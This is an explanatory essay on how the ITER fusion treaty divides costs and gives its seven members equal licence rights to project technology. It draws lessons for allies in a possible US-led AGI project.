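# ITER's rule of equal access to technology, and what it could mean for allies in an AGI project

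## What is ITER, and how much does each member pay?

ITER is an experimental nuclear fusion reactor under construction at Saint-Paul-lez-Durance in the south of France. Its seven members are the European Union, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. The European Union pays about 45 percent of the construction cost and the other six pay about 9 percent each, but the project's treaty gives all seven the same rights to the technology it produces. According to US ITER (2026), the American arm of the project, the United States pays roughly 9 percent of construction costs and 13 percent of operating costs in return for all of the science.

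The treaty is relevant to AI because the United States might one day lead a joint project to build very advanced AI, and allies who helped pay for it would want to know what they would get in return. In ITER, small contributors have the same technology rights as large ones, and some of the governments involved are rivals.

### What the machine is for

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy. ITER's fuel will be deuterium and tritium, two forms of hydrogen that fuse into helium and a neutron. According to the Congressional Research Service's *ITER* (2025), the fuel has to be hotter than 150 million kelvin. No solid container could hold it at that temperature, so ITER will use magnetic fields to hold it inside a doughnut-shaped chamber called a tokamak. Soviet scientists first put a tokamak into operation in 1958.

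ITER aims to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power for at least 400 seconds from 50 megawatts of heating, a tenfold gain. That gain counts only the heating power that goes into the fuel. The plant may need another 300 megawatts of electricity to run, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026), and it will generate no electricity. ITER is meant to show that fusion is feasible, and a later demonstration plant would have to show that it can supply power. A Member that pays for ITER therefore gets knowledge and industrial experience but no electricity to sell, which makes the rules on technology a large part of what it is paying for.

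The seven parties signed the ITER Agreement in Paris on 21 November 2006, and it entered into force in October 2007. The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006) makes each party a Member of a new international body, the ITER Organization, which builds and runs the machine. The European Member is formally Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, through which the EU acts on nuclear matters. Britain took part through Euratom before Brexit. According to ITER's account of its membership, the British government announced in September 2023 that it would not pursue an association agreement to rejoin. Russia is still a Member, and Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) describes its role in ITER as an exception to the EU's sanctions policy.

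### Where construction stands

The ITER Council, on which all seven Members sit, held its 38th meeting on 25 and 26 June 2026. According to ITER (2026), the Council praised the project's progress under Baseline 2024, the schedule and cost plan that ITER's management drew up two years earlier. Because the Members fund the project, their praise is weak evidence of progress, and the assembly work is better evidence. The core of the tokamak has nine wedge-shaped modules, and crews lowered the seventh into place on 25 and 26 November 2026. It weighed about 1,400 tonnes with its lifting rig and had to fit between two modules already in the pit, with less than 5 centimetres to spare on each side at the tightest points. According to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026), the project is about six months ahead of its baseline, and the last two modules are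 expected by the second quarter of 2027. Crews must then weld the modules' sectors into one sealed chamber.

The six-month lead is small compared with the earlier delays. The original target for plasma was 2018, which the Council moved to 2025 in 2016. Under Baseline 2024, fusion with deuterium alone is now planned for 2035, and the Congressional Research Service gives 2039 as the date for full operation. Nineteen years after the treaty took effect, ITER has not yet run an experiment, so the technology that Members have had to share so far comes from designing and manufacturing the machine.

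### The arithmetic of the shares

For construction, the Members divide the cost into eleven equal parts. Europe carries five of them and each of the other six carries one. Five elevenths is 45.45 percent and one eleventh is 9.09 percent. The split changes once the machine is running, as the European Commission sets out in *The ITER Project Status* (2017):

| Member | Construction | Operation and deactivation |
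|---|---|---|
| Euratom (for the EU) | 5/11 (45.45%) | 34% |
| United States | 1/11 (9.09%) | 13% |
| Japan | 1/11 (9.09%) | 13% |
| China, India, Korea, Russia | 1/11 (9.09%) each | 10% each |
| Total | 11/11 | 100% |

Europe therefore pays five times as much as the United States during construction, but only about 2.6 times as much during operation. France covers a fifth of the European share because it hosts the reactor. A fifth of Europe's five elevenths is one eleventh, so France pays about as much towards construction as China or the United States does, although it is not a Member in its own right.

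Published figures for the members' shares differ slightly, mostly because of rounding, but they don't reflect different deals. European Parliament (2011) gives 45.5 percent for Europe and 9.1 percent for each other member, which adds up to 100.1 across all seven. ITER's membership page gives 45.6 and 9.1, which adds up to 100.2. Europe's share is five elevenths, which doesn't round to 45.6, so that figure looks like a small error that others have copied. Fusion for Energy's *What is the European contribution to ITER?* is less precise, giving "up to 50%" for Europe and about 10 percent for each other member. Japan and the EU had agreed on those shares, which have the same five-to-one ratio, when the project had six parties.

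The shares are much harder to express in money. They are shares of an agreed value, which the Members fixed from early estimates. The 2001 estimate for construction was €5,896 million in 2008 prices. Euratom's part was €2,680 million, which is five elevenths to the nearest million. Each Member then promised to deliver its allotted parts whatever they cost. Since a magnet or a steel vessel costs more to make in some countries than in others, two Members with identical shares can spend quite different sums. ITER made this point in an older magazine article, which estimated the total at about €13 billion if European firms did all the manufacturing.

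Costs have since risen a lot. The European Court of Auditors put Europe's contribution alone at €25.8 billion in October 2025, up by €4.2 billion, as Feore (2026) reported in *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global market*. Voltgrid News repeats a figure of €22 billion for the entire project. The two figures can't be measures of the same thing, and probably differ in the years, prices and activities they cover. The Congressional Research Service counts more than $2.9 billion in U.S. contributions from 2007 through 2023, adjusted for inflation. No common set of accounts adds up what the seven Members have spent, so the elevenths are a better basis for comparing what Members pay with what they receive.

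Europe gets some benefits from paying more, because the ITER Agreement weights Council votes by contribution and links the distribution of staff posts to contributions too. Both are proportional rules, under which a partner's rights grow with what it puts in. (Some decisions, such as changing the overall cost sharing, need unanimity, so every Member has a veto over them.) Technology follows an equal-access rule instead, which gives every Member the same licences whatever share it pays.

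### Why the technology arises in seven places

The Members contribute mostly finished components, buildings or staff, which the treaty calls contributions in kind, and give the rest in cash. ITER says that nine-tenths of all contributions are in kind, but the proportion varies. In the Commission's breakdown, Europe's original share was about €1.7 billion in kind and €1 billion in cash.

Each Member delivers its contribution through a Domestic Agency, a legal body with its own staff and budget. Europe's is Fusion for Energy, in Barcelona. In the United States, Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee manages the work for the Department of Energy. The ITER Organization sets the specification for each part, the Domestic Agency hires companies at home to make it, and the finished part is shipped to France.

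Members chose this arrangement partly because they owe components rather than sums in euros, so exchange rates do not affect what they owe. Industrial policy was probably the bigger reason. Members wanted their own companies to learn how to build fusion machinery in preparation for the power plants that might follow ITER. In 2005, the US Congress required by law that any agreement give American manufacturers a share of the high-technology components at least proportionate to what the country paid, and that the United States bear no cost overruns on parts made elsewhere. Congress also required full access to all data from ITER's operations. By early 2026, more than 800 companies in 46 states had contributed to the American part of the project.

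The Members have divided the work finely, even within single components. The vacuum vessel, the steel chamber in which fusion will take place, consists of nine sectors of 440 tonnes each. Europe was originally going to make seven and Korea two, but in 2016 Korea took over two of Europe's, leaving Europe with five and Korea with four. World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026) reported in October that Fusion for Energy worked with Ansaldo Nucleare, Westinghouse and Walter Tosto on the last European sector. ITER's *Sector module insertion* describes a module that combines a vessel sector and thermal panels from Korea with magnet coils from Europe and Japan.

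Sometimes several Members make the same component. ITER's original design called for 24 gyrotrons, devices that heat the fuel with radio-frequency waves. Japan and Russia were each to supply eight, Europe six and India two, according to World Energy. Four teams of engineers therefore solve much the same problem, and each develops its own solutions and habits.

According to the Commission's review, the ITER Organization kept changing the design but did not bear the cost, which the Domestic Agencies had to pay from their own budgets. By December 2015, Fusion for Energy put its overruns at more than €2 billion. The Council then set up a reserve fund, paid for by all the Members, to cover such changes.

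Much of the valuable knowledge is in factories in Korea, Italy, Japan or the United States, held by companies that signed a contract with a Domestic Agency but never signed the treaty. If the Members had instead sent cash to one laboratory in France, that laboratory would own most new inventions and could share them by opening its files. The ITER Agreement therefore obliges the Members and the ITER Organization to put terms on intellectual property into every contract they place for the work. How much access a Member gets depends partly on what those contracts contain.

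### Patents, secrets and licences

Suppose a company working for the Japanese Domestic Agency finds a better way to make a gyrotron. It can protect the discovery in two main ways. One is a patent, a state-granted right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a limited time, usually twenty years. In return, the owner has to publish a description good enough for a specialist to reproduce the invention. A patent applies only in the countries that grant it, so the company would need one in each market it cares about.

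The other way to protect an invention is to keep it secret. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because others don't have it, and that its owner takes reasonable care to keep hidden. It needs no registration and can last indefinitely, but it gives no protection against a rival who works out the same thing independently, and the protection ends permanently once the information becomes public. Manufacturers often use both methods, patenting the device and keeping secret the temperatures, tolerances and techniques that make production reliable.

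A licence is permission to use something that another party owns. If the Japanese company grants an exclusive licence, only the licensee may use the invention, and usually even the company must stay out of the licensed field. A non-exclusive licence leaves the company free to use the invention and license it to others. The licensee may owe a royalty, a payment that normally depends on use or sales, unless the licence is royalty-free. Some licences also let the licensee pass the permission on to a third party by granting a sub-licence. This right matters a great deal to governments because they seldom build gyrotrons themselves, and without it a Member could not let its own industry use the technology it had licensed.

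A licence removes a legal obstacle, but it does not by itself give the licensee drawings, an engineer to explain them or a workshop capable of the work. A Member can therefore have the right to build a component without knowing how.

### What there would be to share in an AGI project

AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, and an AGI project is a government-backed effort, in this case led by the United States, to build AI that matches people at essentially all economically useful tasks. Such a project would produce at least two things a partner might want to have. The first is the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. They fit in a computer file, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model without asking anyone. The second is the methods, meaning the algorithms, training code, data recipes and experimental findings used to produce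 a model. A partner with only the weights has one finished model, which will become outdated. To train the next one, it would need the methods, along with the chips, data and people to apply them. A partner might also get neither and instead receive access through an API (application programming interface), which lets its programs send requests to the model over a network while the owner keeps the weights. For everyday work this can be as useful as having the file, but the owner can monitor, limit or end the partner's use at any time.

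## What does the ITER Agreement promise every member?

The ITER Agreement gives every Member the same rights to the project's technology, but the strength of those rights depends on how the technology is used. For publicly funded fusion research, access is free and permanent. For commercial fusion, the owner of an invention may charge for a licence, but it can't refuse one or give a Member worse terms than its other customers. Outside fusion, the owner can usually refuse a licence or set its own terms. The rules are in Article 10 of the Agreement and in its Annex on Information and Intellectual Property (the IP Annex), which is as binding as the rest of the treaty.

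### "Equally" and "equitable"

In the preamble, the parties recognise that they will share scientific and technological benefits "equally" for fusion energy research, and the project's other benefits on an "equitable" basis. Equal shares are the same size. Equitable shares are fair ones, and a fair share can be bigger for a party that pays more. The preamble has no list of the "other benefits", but they presumably include manufacturing contracts and jobs. (Council votes and staff posts do follow contributions.)

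Article 10(1) creates obligations, whereas a treaty's preamble normally only helps lawyers to interpret the text. The Article requires the Members and the ITER Organization to support "the widest appropriate dissemination" of what they generate, and to apply the rules in a way that is "equal and non-discriminatory for all Members and the ITER Organization". The duty to disseminate is weak because a Member can always argue about what is appropriate. The duty not to discriminate is firmer, and it is broader than the preamble because it isn't limited to research, so a Member that wants a commercial licence can also insist on equal treatment.

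Equal treatment here means that all Members face the same terms, which may include a price. Suppose a Korean owner charges a royalty for commercial use of an invention. Europe could not ask for a discount for having paid five times as much as Korea towards construction, and the owner could not charge the United States extra for having paid less than Europe. The IP Annex does not mention the size of a Member's contribution. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2006), which asked European governments to approve the treaty, described the intellectual property rules in one short paragraph, as resting on wide dissemination and equal treatment of the Members.

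### What counts as generated by the project

Most of the rules concern Generated IP, which is intellectual property that a Member, one of its contractors or the ITER Organization creates in carrying out the Agreement. The term covers patents, designs and documented secrets, such as a written manufacturing procedure that its owner has kept confidential. Background IP, which a company created earlier or outside the project, comes under weaker rules.

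The IP Annex has separate rules for "information", meaning published data, drawings, reports and documented research methods that don't count as intellectual property. A Member may translate, copy and distribute any information that arises directly from the project, but only for non-commercial use. Under Article 10(2), the ITER Organization must also publish its scientific results or make them widely available in some other way. It may first wait "a reasonable period of time" to allow for patent applications.

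The line between Background IP and Generated IP matters a lot because a contractor would often benefit from having an invention count as its own earlier work. European contracts put the burden of establishing this on the contractor. In the presentation *Intellectual Property and Information Issues* (2010), Sáez, an official of Fusion for Energy, the European Domestic Agency, explained to Europe's fusion laboratories that anything they had not declared as background would count as generated by the project. The contract terms in Fusion for Energy's *Intellectual Property Rights Rules* (2022) also cover contractors that hold back an invention until the contract is over. If a contractor applies for a patent on the same subject within 24 months of finishing, the invention counts as generated under the contract unless the contractor can show that it was independent work.

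The ITER Organization has a similar position on secrecy. Grammatico (2013), writing as one of its legal advisers in *Intellectual Property in the ITER Legal Framework*, explained that a contractor must declare any trade secrets before it wins the contract and cannot announce halfway through the work that its reports contain them.

### Owners and licensees

The Members have equal access to ITER's technology, but they do not jointly own all of it. Under Article 4.1.1 of the IP Annex, the Member, Domestic Agency or contractor that generates an invention may take all the rights in it, in every country. Each Member settles with its own companies which of them will be the owner. The ITER Organization owns what it generates (Article 5.1.1), including inventions by its own employees and by staff on loan from the Members (Article 6.1). If the United States sends an engineer to France and she invents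 something there as a member of the ITER staff, the ITER Organization owns the invention and the United States gets a licence on the same terms as China.

Creators jointly own an invention only if they made it together and their contributions cannot be separated for patent purposes. They must then agree on how to use it.

The European contract terms show how a company can own an invention that seven governments are entitled to use. The contractor becomes the owner, and Fusion for Energy receives a worldwide, irrevocable, royalty-free licence that it may pass on to others in carrying out its tasks. Several further terms protect that access:

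- The contractor owns only the results it has reported, so it gains nothing by keeping quiet about one.
- If it doesn't want to pay for a patent in some country, the agency may take over ownership there.
- For nuclear applications it may grant only non-exclusive licences. An exclusive licence would shut out the other Members.
- It needs the agency's written consent to sell the invention, and the buyer takes on the same obligations.

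Ownership can also vary within a single Member. A second model contract, Fusion for Energy's *Intellectual Property Provisions*, splits ownership equally between the agency and the contractor. The difference hardly matters to a laboratory in Japan or India, because the treaty obliges Europe to secure the same licences for that laboratory under either contract.

### Three levels of access

The terms of a licence depend on what the Member wants to do with the invention, and to some extent on who made it.

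| Use | Invention by a Member, Domestic Agency or contractor | Invention by the ITER Organization |
|---|---|---|
| Publicly sponsored fusion research | The Member must grant an irrevocable, royalty-free, non-exclusive licence (4.1.2) | Same licence, for any fusion research and development (5.1.2) |
| Commercial fusion | The Member must make a non-exclusive licence available, on terms no less favourable than third parties get; it may charge (4.1.3) | Same (5.1.3) |
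| Uses outside fusion | The treaty only encourages a commercial arrangement (4.1.4) | Unclear: 5.1.3 covers "commercial use" and does not mention fusion |

The research licence is the strongest of these. It is irrevocable, so an owner can't cancel it in a later commercial or political dispute. Members have a right to the licence, but they still have to request it and sign an agreement. *The framework for sharing ITER intellectual property* (Takano, 2016), written for ITER's legal office, describes registering an invention as a step towards a licence agreement between two Domestic Agencies, or between an agency and the ITER Organization.

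For commercial fusion, the IP Annex uses a most-favoured-customer clause. If a Korean owner licenses an invention to a German firm for a 3 percent royalty and to a Korean firm for 2 percent, it must offer the United States 2 percent or better, because the comparison includes customers in the owner's own country. This prevents a Member from subsidising its own industry with cheaper licences. Once the owner has offered terms that meet this test, it can't refuse the licence and can revoke it only if the licensee breaks the contract.

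The clause has two weaknesses. An owner that uses the invention in its own factory is not a third party, so it pays no royalty while its competitors do. And if the owner has never licensed the invention, there is no earlier royalty to compare its price with. The Annex neither caps that first price nor gives a formula for calculating it. An owner could therefore keep a Member's industry out without discriminating, by charging everyone else the same high royalty.

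A Member that thinks a price is unfair has few ways to force a resolution. Under Article 25 of the Agreement, the two sides first consult each other. If that fails, either can ask the chair of the Council to mediate, and the mediator must produce a report with a recommendation within a fixed period. The dispute goes to arbitration only if both sides agree, and no court has automatic jurisdiction. This matters less for the research licence because it is free, which leaves little to dispute.

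#### Where the ITER Organization's inventions differ

The agreement's wording makes the ITER Organization's own inventions slightly easier to use than those of members. Article 4.1.2 limits the royalty-free licence to "publicly sponsored" fusion research and development programmes, but Article 5.1.2, which covers the Organization's inventions, omits those words. A private company that pays for its own fusion experiments could therefore use an invention by ITER staff for free if its government granted it a sub-licence, but might have to pay for a similar invention from a Korean or Italian factory.

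The other difference is that Article 4.1.3 refers to "commercial fusion use" and Article 5.1.3 only to "commercial use". Under a literal reading of Article 5.1.3, a Member could demand a licence for an invention by ITER staff and let its companies use it in medicine or electronics. The missing word "fusion" could be a drafting slip. The ITER Organization's own summary of the rules, *Intellectual property*, distinguishes public fusion research, commercial fusion and uses outside fusion, and makes no exception for inventions by its staff. But the Annex itself gives some support to the literal reading. For Background IP that the ITER Organization uses, the drafters wrote one paragraph on commercial fusion and another on other purposes. For its Generated IP, they wrote only one paragraph on commercial use, which makes sense if they meant it to cover all commercial uses.

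### Passing a licence on

The licences go to the Members, which can sub-license them to their laboratories and companies. Under the IP Annex, a Member may sub-license research use only within its own territory, and commercial use only to its own domestic companies there. The United States could pass a Korean invention to a laboratory in Tennessee or a company in Massachusetts, but not to a company in Britain or Canada, even though both are close allies.

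The Council sets the rules for licensing technology to companies from countries outside the project, and its decision must be unanimous. Every Member can therefore veto these rules, including a Member that made none of the technology.

The American procedure for sharing documents has a similar limit. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Accessing ITER Information*, the laboratory can share material only with US entities, which include any company licensed to do business in the United States. The American branch of a foreign firm may therefore qualify. The laboratory also shares only material produced by the American part of the project, and forwards requests for other Members' material to the ITER Organization.

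### Finding out what there is to license

Members need to know about each other's inventions before they can ask to license them. Under Article 2.4, a Member that generates intellectual property, or acquires full ownership of it, must notify all the other Members and the ITER Organization "in a timely manner" and provide details. It must do the same when it seeks a patent or other protection. If it decides not to seek protection in a country, it must tell the ITER Organization, which may then apply there in its place.

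Article 2.4 may not cover a contractor that owns its own invention, because the contractor is not a Member. In Europe, contracts close this gap by requiring the contractor to report every result to the agency, and Grammatico lists declaring Generated IP as a general obligation of the project. The declarations go into a database run by the ITER Organization. According to Takano, the database also holds declarations of Background IP, publications and licences, and specialists from each Domestic Agency have met every year since 2009 to discuss how the sharing is going.

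Members must also keep records of the licences they grant and let the other Members see them (Article 4.1.5). This helps Members use the most-favoured-customer clause, since they can check what others have received before accepting an offer. But the Annex doesn't specify what a record must contain, and a record without the price would be little help.

### Licences that outlast membership

Any Member except Euratom, which hosts the reactor, may leave once the Agreement has been in force for ten years, a point it reached in October 2017. A Member that gives notice leaves at the end of the following financial year and still owes its full contribution to construction. If it leaves while the reactor is operating, it must also pay its share of decommissioning.

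In return, a Member that withdraws keeps its licences. Article 9.2 of the IP Annex preserves the Members' rights and obligations, "in particular all granted licenses", after a withdrawal and after the end of the treaty. Article 26 of the Agreement also protects rights that existed before a Party withdrew. A former Member could keep using a Korean invention in its public research without paying, and Korea could keep using the former Member's inventions.

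It is less clear whether a former Member would keep its right to licences that it was entitled to but never requested. It could argue that it would, because Article 9.2 covers "rights conferred" as well as licences granted, but it would be safer to obtain the licences before giving notice. The duty to license is owed to "other Members", so it would not cover a former Member for inventions made after it left. A country that left now would keep its rights to the knowledge gained in the factories but would probably get no licences to inventions from ITER's years of operation.

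The Agreement has an initial term of 35 years, which ends in October 2042, and normally reserves the last five for shutting the machine down. Full operation is now scheduled to begin only in 2039, so the Members will almost certainly have to extend the treaty. They can do so by unanimous vote, for up to ten years in total. Even with the full extension, the treaty would end in 2052, probably before many fusion power plants exist. Without Article 9.2, the commercial licences could lapse just as companies began to need them.

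### The Korean jig

One small invention illustrates all three levels. ITER's magnets need direct current, so Korea is supplying converters that produce it from alternating current. Each converter contains stacks of thyristors (semiconductor switches) clamped to a thick metal conductor called a busbar. Mounting a thyristor by hand used to take three people. According to the ITER Organization's *ITER Members share inventions and solutions*, Hyun-Kook Shin of the Korean Domestic Agency invented a jig that holds the parts in position, so one person can do the job faster.

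The patent record *A Stack Mount Jig* (Choi, Oh and colleagues, 2016) lists Shin as one of nine inventors. The jig has two blocks that press on the front and back of the busbar. Each block has a groove in its upper surface to hold a thyristor, and turning a shaft moves the blocks together or apart. The invention is in ITER's database, and other Members can request rights to it.

The patent on record is Korean, so it has no force in the United States. Unless someone also patented the jig there, any American may build one from the published description without a licence. For this example, we assume the Korean owner also holds an American patent.

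A US public laboratory wants the jig to build converters for a fusion experiment. Korea must license it to the United States for free, and the United States can then sub-license it to the laboratory. Korea can't revoke the licence, and the laboratory could keep using the jig even if the United States left ITER.

A US fusion company wants the technology for the converters in a power plant. Korea must make a licence available for this use too, through the American government, but may charge a royalty. The terms can be no worse than those Korea gives to Korean or Japanese firms. If the company were still at the research stage and had a grant from the Department of Energy, it could argue that its work was part of a publicly sponsored programme and that it owed no royalty. The Annex does not define "publicly sponsored", so it isn't clear who would win.

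A US chip maker wants to use the jig to assemble power electronics for trains, but it has no right to a licence. The treaty encourages Korea to reach an arrangement, and Korea might well do so for the royalties, but it could also refuse or grant an exclusive licence to a Korean competitor. In Europe, too, contractors are freer outside the nuclear field. They only have to inform Fusion for Energy before granting such a licence. The chip maker's position would be better if ITER staff in France had invented the jig, because it could then rely on the absence of the word "fusion" in Article 5.1.3.

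The jig is simple enough that a good engineer could probably make one from the patent's drawings, which won't be true of a superconducting magnet.

### "9 percent for 100 percent"

American officials describe the bargain with a slogan, which US ITER's *Project History* gives as "~9% for 100% of ITER technology and science". A later US ITER fact sheet (2025) is more carefully worded. It adds the higher American share of operating costs and describes the return as all of "ITER science and intellectual discovery". On its membership page, the international ITER organisation says that each Member pays a portion of the costs and in return benefits from all the scientific results and "all generated intellectual property".

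The American share is 9 percent for construction and higher for operation and decommissioning, so it will be more than 9 percent over the whole life of the project.

All seven Members can get 100 percent of the technology because the licences are non-exclusive and one laboratory's use of an invention doesn't limit the others' use. So the slogan doesn't describe an advantage for the United States over the other Members. China and Russia also get 100 percent for about 9 percent of construction costs, and each pays a smaller share of operating costs than the United States does.

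The 100 percent figure is accurate for scientific results, but it is worth less than it sounds because Article 10(2) requires the ITER Organization to make those results widely available. Countries that pay nothing can read them too. The additional benefit of membership is mostly participation in the project. A Member's scientists can propose and run experiments, as US ITER points out, and can learn the results before publication.

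The slogan is most accurate for Generated IP in publicly sponsored fusion research, where the United States is entitled to use everything the project generates, without further payment or a time limit. In commercial fusion, it is entitled to a licence for everything, but its 9 percent contribution doesn't cover the royalties. Outside fusion, the slogan is wrong for most inventions, because a Member, its agency or a contractor will usually own them and can decline to license them. In all three cases, the United States fully owns only what it or its companies generated alone.

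Some versions of the promise go further than the treaty. In May, an ITER speaker at the ICTP-IAEA Fusion Energy School (2026) in Trieste showed slides in which the seven members share "all intellectual property". That is wrong if it includes Background IP, which stays with the companies that brought it. The word "technology" in the American slogan has the same problem, because the design of a converter or a magnet may also depend on something its manufacturer already knew.

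## What do the ITER rules leave out?

The ITER rules give Members only weak rights to the secrets that companies brought to the project, and no rights to skills that nobody has written down. They also let a Member hold back technology that its export control laws forbid it to send abroad. A Member could therefore have a licence to every new ITER invention and still not know how to make some of the parts.

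Governments hire companies largely for their existing expertise, so much of the technology in ITER is older than the contracts. In February 2011 the ITER Organization set up a board to oversee intellectual property. Its chair, David Campbell, expected the project to involve "a lot of background intellectual property" (Arnoux 2011, *Safeguarding ITER inventions*). He wanted this property protected well enough for companies to trust the project with it.

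### Patents and secrets from before the project

Background IP includes technology developed after the ITER Agreement, as long as it arose outside the project. For example, if a company perfected a process for another customer in 2020, that process is background IP. The company still owns it under Article 4.2.1 of the IP Annex, as printed in the Official Journal of the European Union.

For research, other Members have rights to Background IP only if a contractor has built it into a part for ITER and the project needs it to build, operate or do research with the machine, or to maintain or repair the part. The Council can also decide, before a public procurement, that the project needs a piece of Background IP. The Members' rights then depend on whether the IP is secret.

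Article 4.2.2 entitles the Members and the ITER Organization to a free, irrevocable licence to use Background IP that isn't secret, such as a patent, in publicly sponsored fusion research. This licence is almost as good as the research licence for Generated IP, except that a Member may sub-license it only to research institutes and universities. Under Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Patent Rights* (2025), American suppliers grant the licence by signing their contracts. European contractors grant it when Fusion for Energy asks.

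If the Background IP is confidential know-how, such as a manufacturing process, only the ITER Organization gets a free licence (Article 4.2.3). It may use the know-how only to build, operate, maintain and repair its own facilities. The owner marks the documents as confidential, and the ITER Organization must pay for any damage if it misuses them.

The other Members have to pay, even for public research. Under Article 4.2.4, the Member whose contractor used the know-how must make its "best efforts" either to license it for a fee or to supply the finished part. The most-favoured-customer rule applies here too. But "best efforts" only requires a Member to try, so it can comply even if the others get neither the licence nor the part. And because selling the part is enough, a company could supply parts for decades without revealing how it makes them.

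For commercial fusion, Article 4.2.5 covers both patents and secrets. The Member must use its best efforts to make the component available on reasonable terms, or to license the technology behind it. This is weaker than the rule for Generated IP, which requires the Member to make a licence available. Outside fusion, the treaty only encourages owners to share (Article 4.2.6).

A company that patents its earlier work must give the Members free research licences, but it can charge them if it keeps the same work secret. Sáez drew this contrast for European laboratories in 2010, with free licences for registered rights and best efforts for secrets. The exception covers only secrets from earlier work. A secret process that a company devises and documents while carrying out its ITER contract is Generated IP, so the other Members get it free for public research.

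There is a good reason to treat old secrets differently. A company that had to give its best process to laboratories in six other territories, some of them working with its competitors, might not bid. The project would then have to do without the process or pay someone to reinvent it.

### A secret coating

Suppose an American company has spent its own money developing a secret process for coating steel, which it uses on aircraft engines. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which manages the American contribution to ITER, hires the company to coat a part. Nobody can repair the part without the company's written recipe.

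The ITER Organization may use the recipe for free to repair the part. It is less clear whether it could give the recipe to an outside repair firm. Article 4.2.2 lets the ITER Organization sub-license non-secret Background IP, but Article 4.2.3 has no such provision for secrets. The confidentiality arrangement with the company would have to specify whether this is allowed.

The US government may never learn how to make a part that it is paying for. Under Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Technical Data* (2025), a supplier may withhold secrets that it developed at private expense. It must identify what it is withholding and deliver "form, fit, and function data" instead, which is enough to install a replacement and check its performance, but not to make one. An earlier version of the contract terms, *Technical Data* (2011), allowed the laboratory to inspect withheld documents at the supplier's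 premises for up to three years after delivery, to check that they qualified.

A public laboratory in Korea that wanted the same coating for its own fusion experiment could seek a paid licence or buy coated parts. The American contract is stricter than the treaty, because the company must provide one or the other, not just try to. But the US Department of Energy can waive the licence requirement for good cause, even before the company signs. The waiver applies to the licence, so the laboratory could perhaps still insist on buying parts. The department put a similar waiver, for commercial licences, into its contract with Oak Ridge's operator in 2008.

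Korea might also get the manuals and the form, fit and function data. The 2011 terms gave Members unlimited rights to this material. The 2025 terms give those rights only to the US government, which may extend them to Members as far as the ITER Agreement requires, so Members now depend on the US government to pass the material on.

| Who wants the coating | If the process is secret | If the company had patented it |
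|---|---|---|
| ITER Organization | Free use, only to build, run and repair ITER | Free licence, with a right to sub-license |
| Korean public laboratory | Paid licence or finished parts | Free licence through the Korean government |
| Korean company building a fusion power plant | Parts on reasonable terms, or best efforts towards a licence | Same |
| Korean aircraft manufacturer | No right | No right |
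| British fusion company | No right | No right |

Europe, China, India, Japan and Russia are in the same position as Korea. Europe's 45 percent share of construction does not entitle it to the recipe.

The company might also improve the coating while working for ITER. A documented improvement would normally be Generated IP, which Korea could use for free in public research, but the improvement would be of little use without the original recipe. American contracts that protect privately developed processes also protect "minor modifications" to them, so the company could keep a small improvement secret too.

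Members might do better if the ITER Organization had bought the part itself. Under Article 5.2.1, the Organization is to seek the rights it needs to sub-license Background IP to Members, free of charge, for fusion research, and the article has no exception for secrets. But the Organization can pass on only the rights it has obtained, and the company could refuse to sell them.

### Skills that nobody has written down

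The IP Annex does not cover tacit knowledge. The coating recipe might give a temperature and a time, but the people who run the furnace also know from the colour of the steel when a batch is going wrong. Under Article 1.3, know-how can count as intellectual property only if it is unpublished, "in written or otherwise documented form", kept confidential by its owner, and not generally available from other sources. The Annex's separate category of "information" is also limited to published or documented material.

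Members therefore cannot demand tacit knowledge, even if the furnace operators acquired it while making parts for ITER at public expense. The ITER Agreement allows Members to send staff and visiting researchers to the ITER Organization, where they can learn by working on the machine. But the IP Annex gives Members no right to send engineers to the factory where the company applies the coating.

European contractors can't list such skills as Background IP either. Fusion for Energy's *Guide to Filling in the Background Declaration* requires each item to be concrete and specific, and excludes general experience. This prevents a company from claiming as Background IP everything its engineers know, but it also means the declaration leaves out the experience a Member might most want to learn from.

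### How companies declare their earlier work

A company bidding for a contract with the ITER Organization must fill in its *Declaration of Background Intellectual Property* (2024). The form has separate pages for patents, copyright, software and databases, trademarks, and know-how and trade secrets. The company must describe each secret, explain whether the project needs it, and name the people who created it. It must also list any outsiders who have seen the secret and say whether they signed a non-disclosure agreement. A secret that the owner has shared without a duty of confidentiality no longer meets the treaty's definition.

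ITER attaches the declaration to the contract and bases any access rights on it. A company with nothing to declare still has to sign it. The form also discloses the company's background to any other contractor involved, so the coating company would need to describe its process well enough to establish its claim without revealing the recipe.

In Europe, undeclared work counts as generated by the project, so leaving something out can hurt the contractor. A contractor can declare an item after signing only if it can justify the delay and Fusion for Energy agrees. If the contractor uses another firm's technology under licence, it must get that firm's permission for the uses that the ITER rules require. It also has to flag its confidential items, because Fusion for Energy accepts no liability for disclosing unflagged ones.

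When the contract ends, Fusion for Energy compares this declaration with a second one listing the results. Fusion for Energy's *Guide to filling in the foreground declaration* says the contractor must state whether each result depends on Background IP. That statement would reveal the problem with the improved coating before another Member relied on a licence to use it.

American suppliers have to mark their secret documents as well. If the coating company delivers its recipe without a restrictive marking, the government gets unlimited rights to it. The company normally has six months to ask for a correction, but it can't recover the secret if the government has already released the recipe without restriction.

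### Peaceful use and export control

Article 20 of the ITER Agreement allows Members to use the technology they receive only for peaceful purposes, and bars them from passing it to any third party for nuclear weapons or other non-peaceful uses. It does not limit how Members use technology they developed independently of ITER.

In *Fusion Energy in Nuclear Weapons Law*, Sauter (2026) calls the ITER Agreement the only international treaty that directly addresses the link between fusion and nuclear weapons, but finds its means of ensuring compliance "very limited". Members must take "appropriate measures", and the Council must set a policy and work with international bodies, but there are no inspections like those the International Atomic Energy Agency runs for nuclear material. Sauter infers that the governments saw little risk of an international fusion experiment helping anyone to build a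 bomb.

The fifth paragraph of Article 20 has more effect on technology sharing. It lets a Member withhold materials, equipment or technology if sharing them would break its own export control laws or related rules. The exception applies to the whole Agreement, including the IP Annex. In *Export Control*, Maas (2013), the ITER Organization's contact for the subject, said in a personal capacity that the exception acknowledges the "primacy" of the Members' laws.

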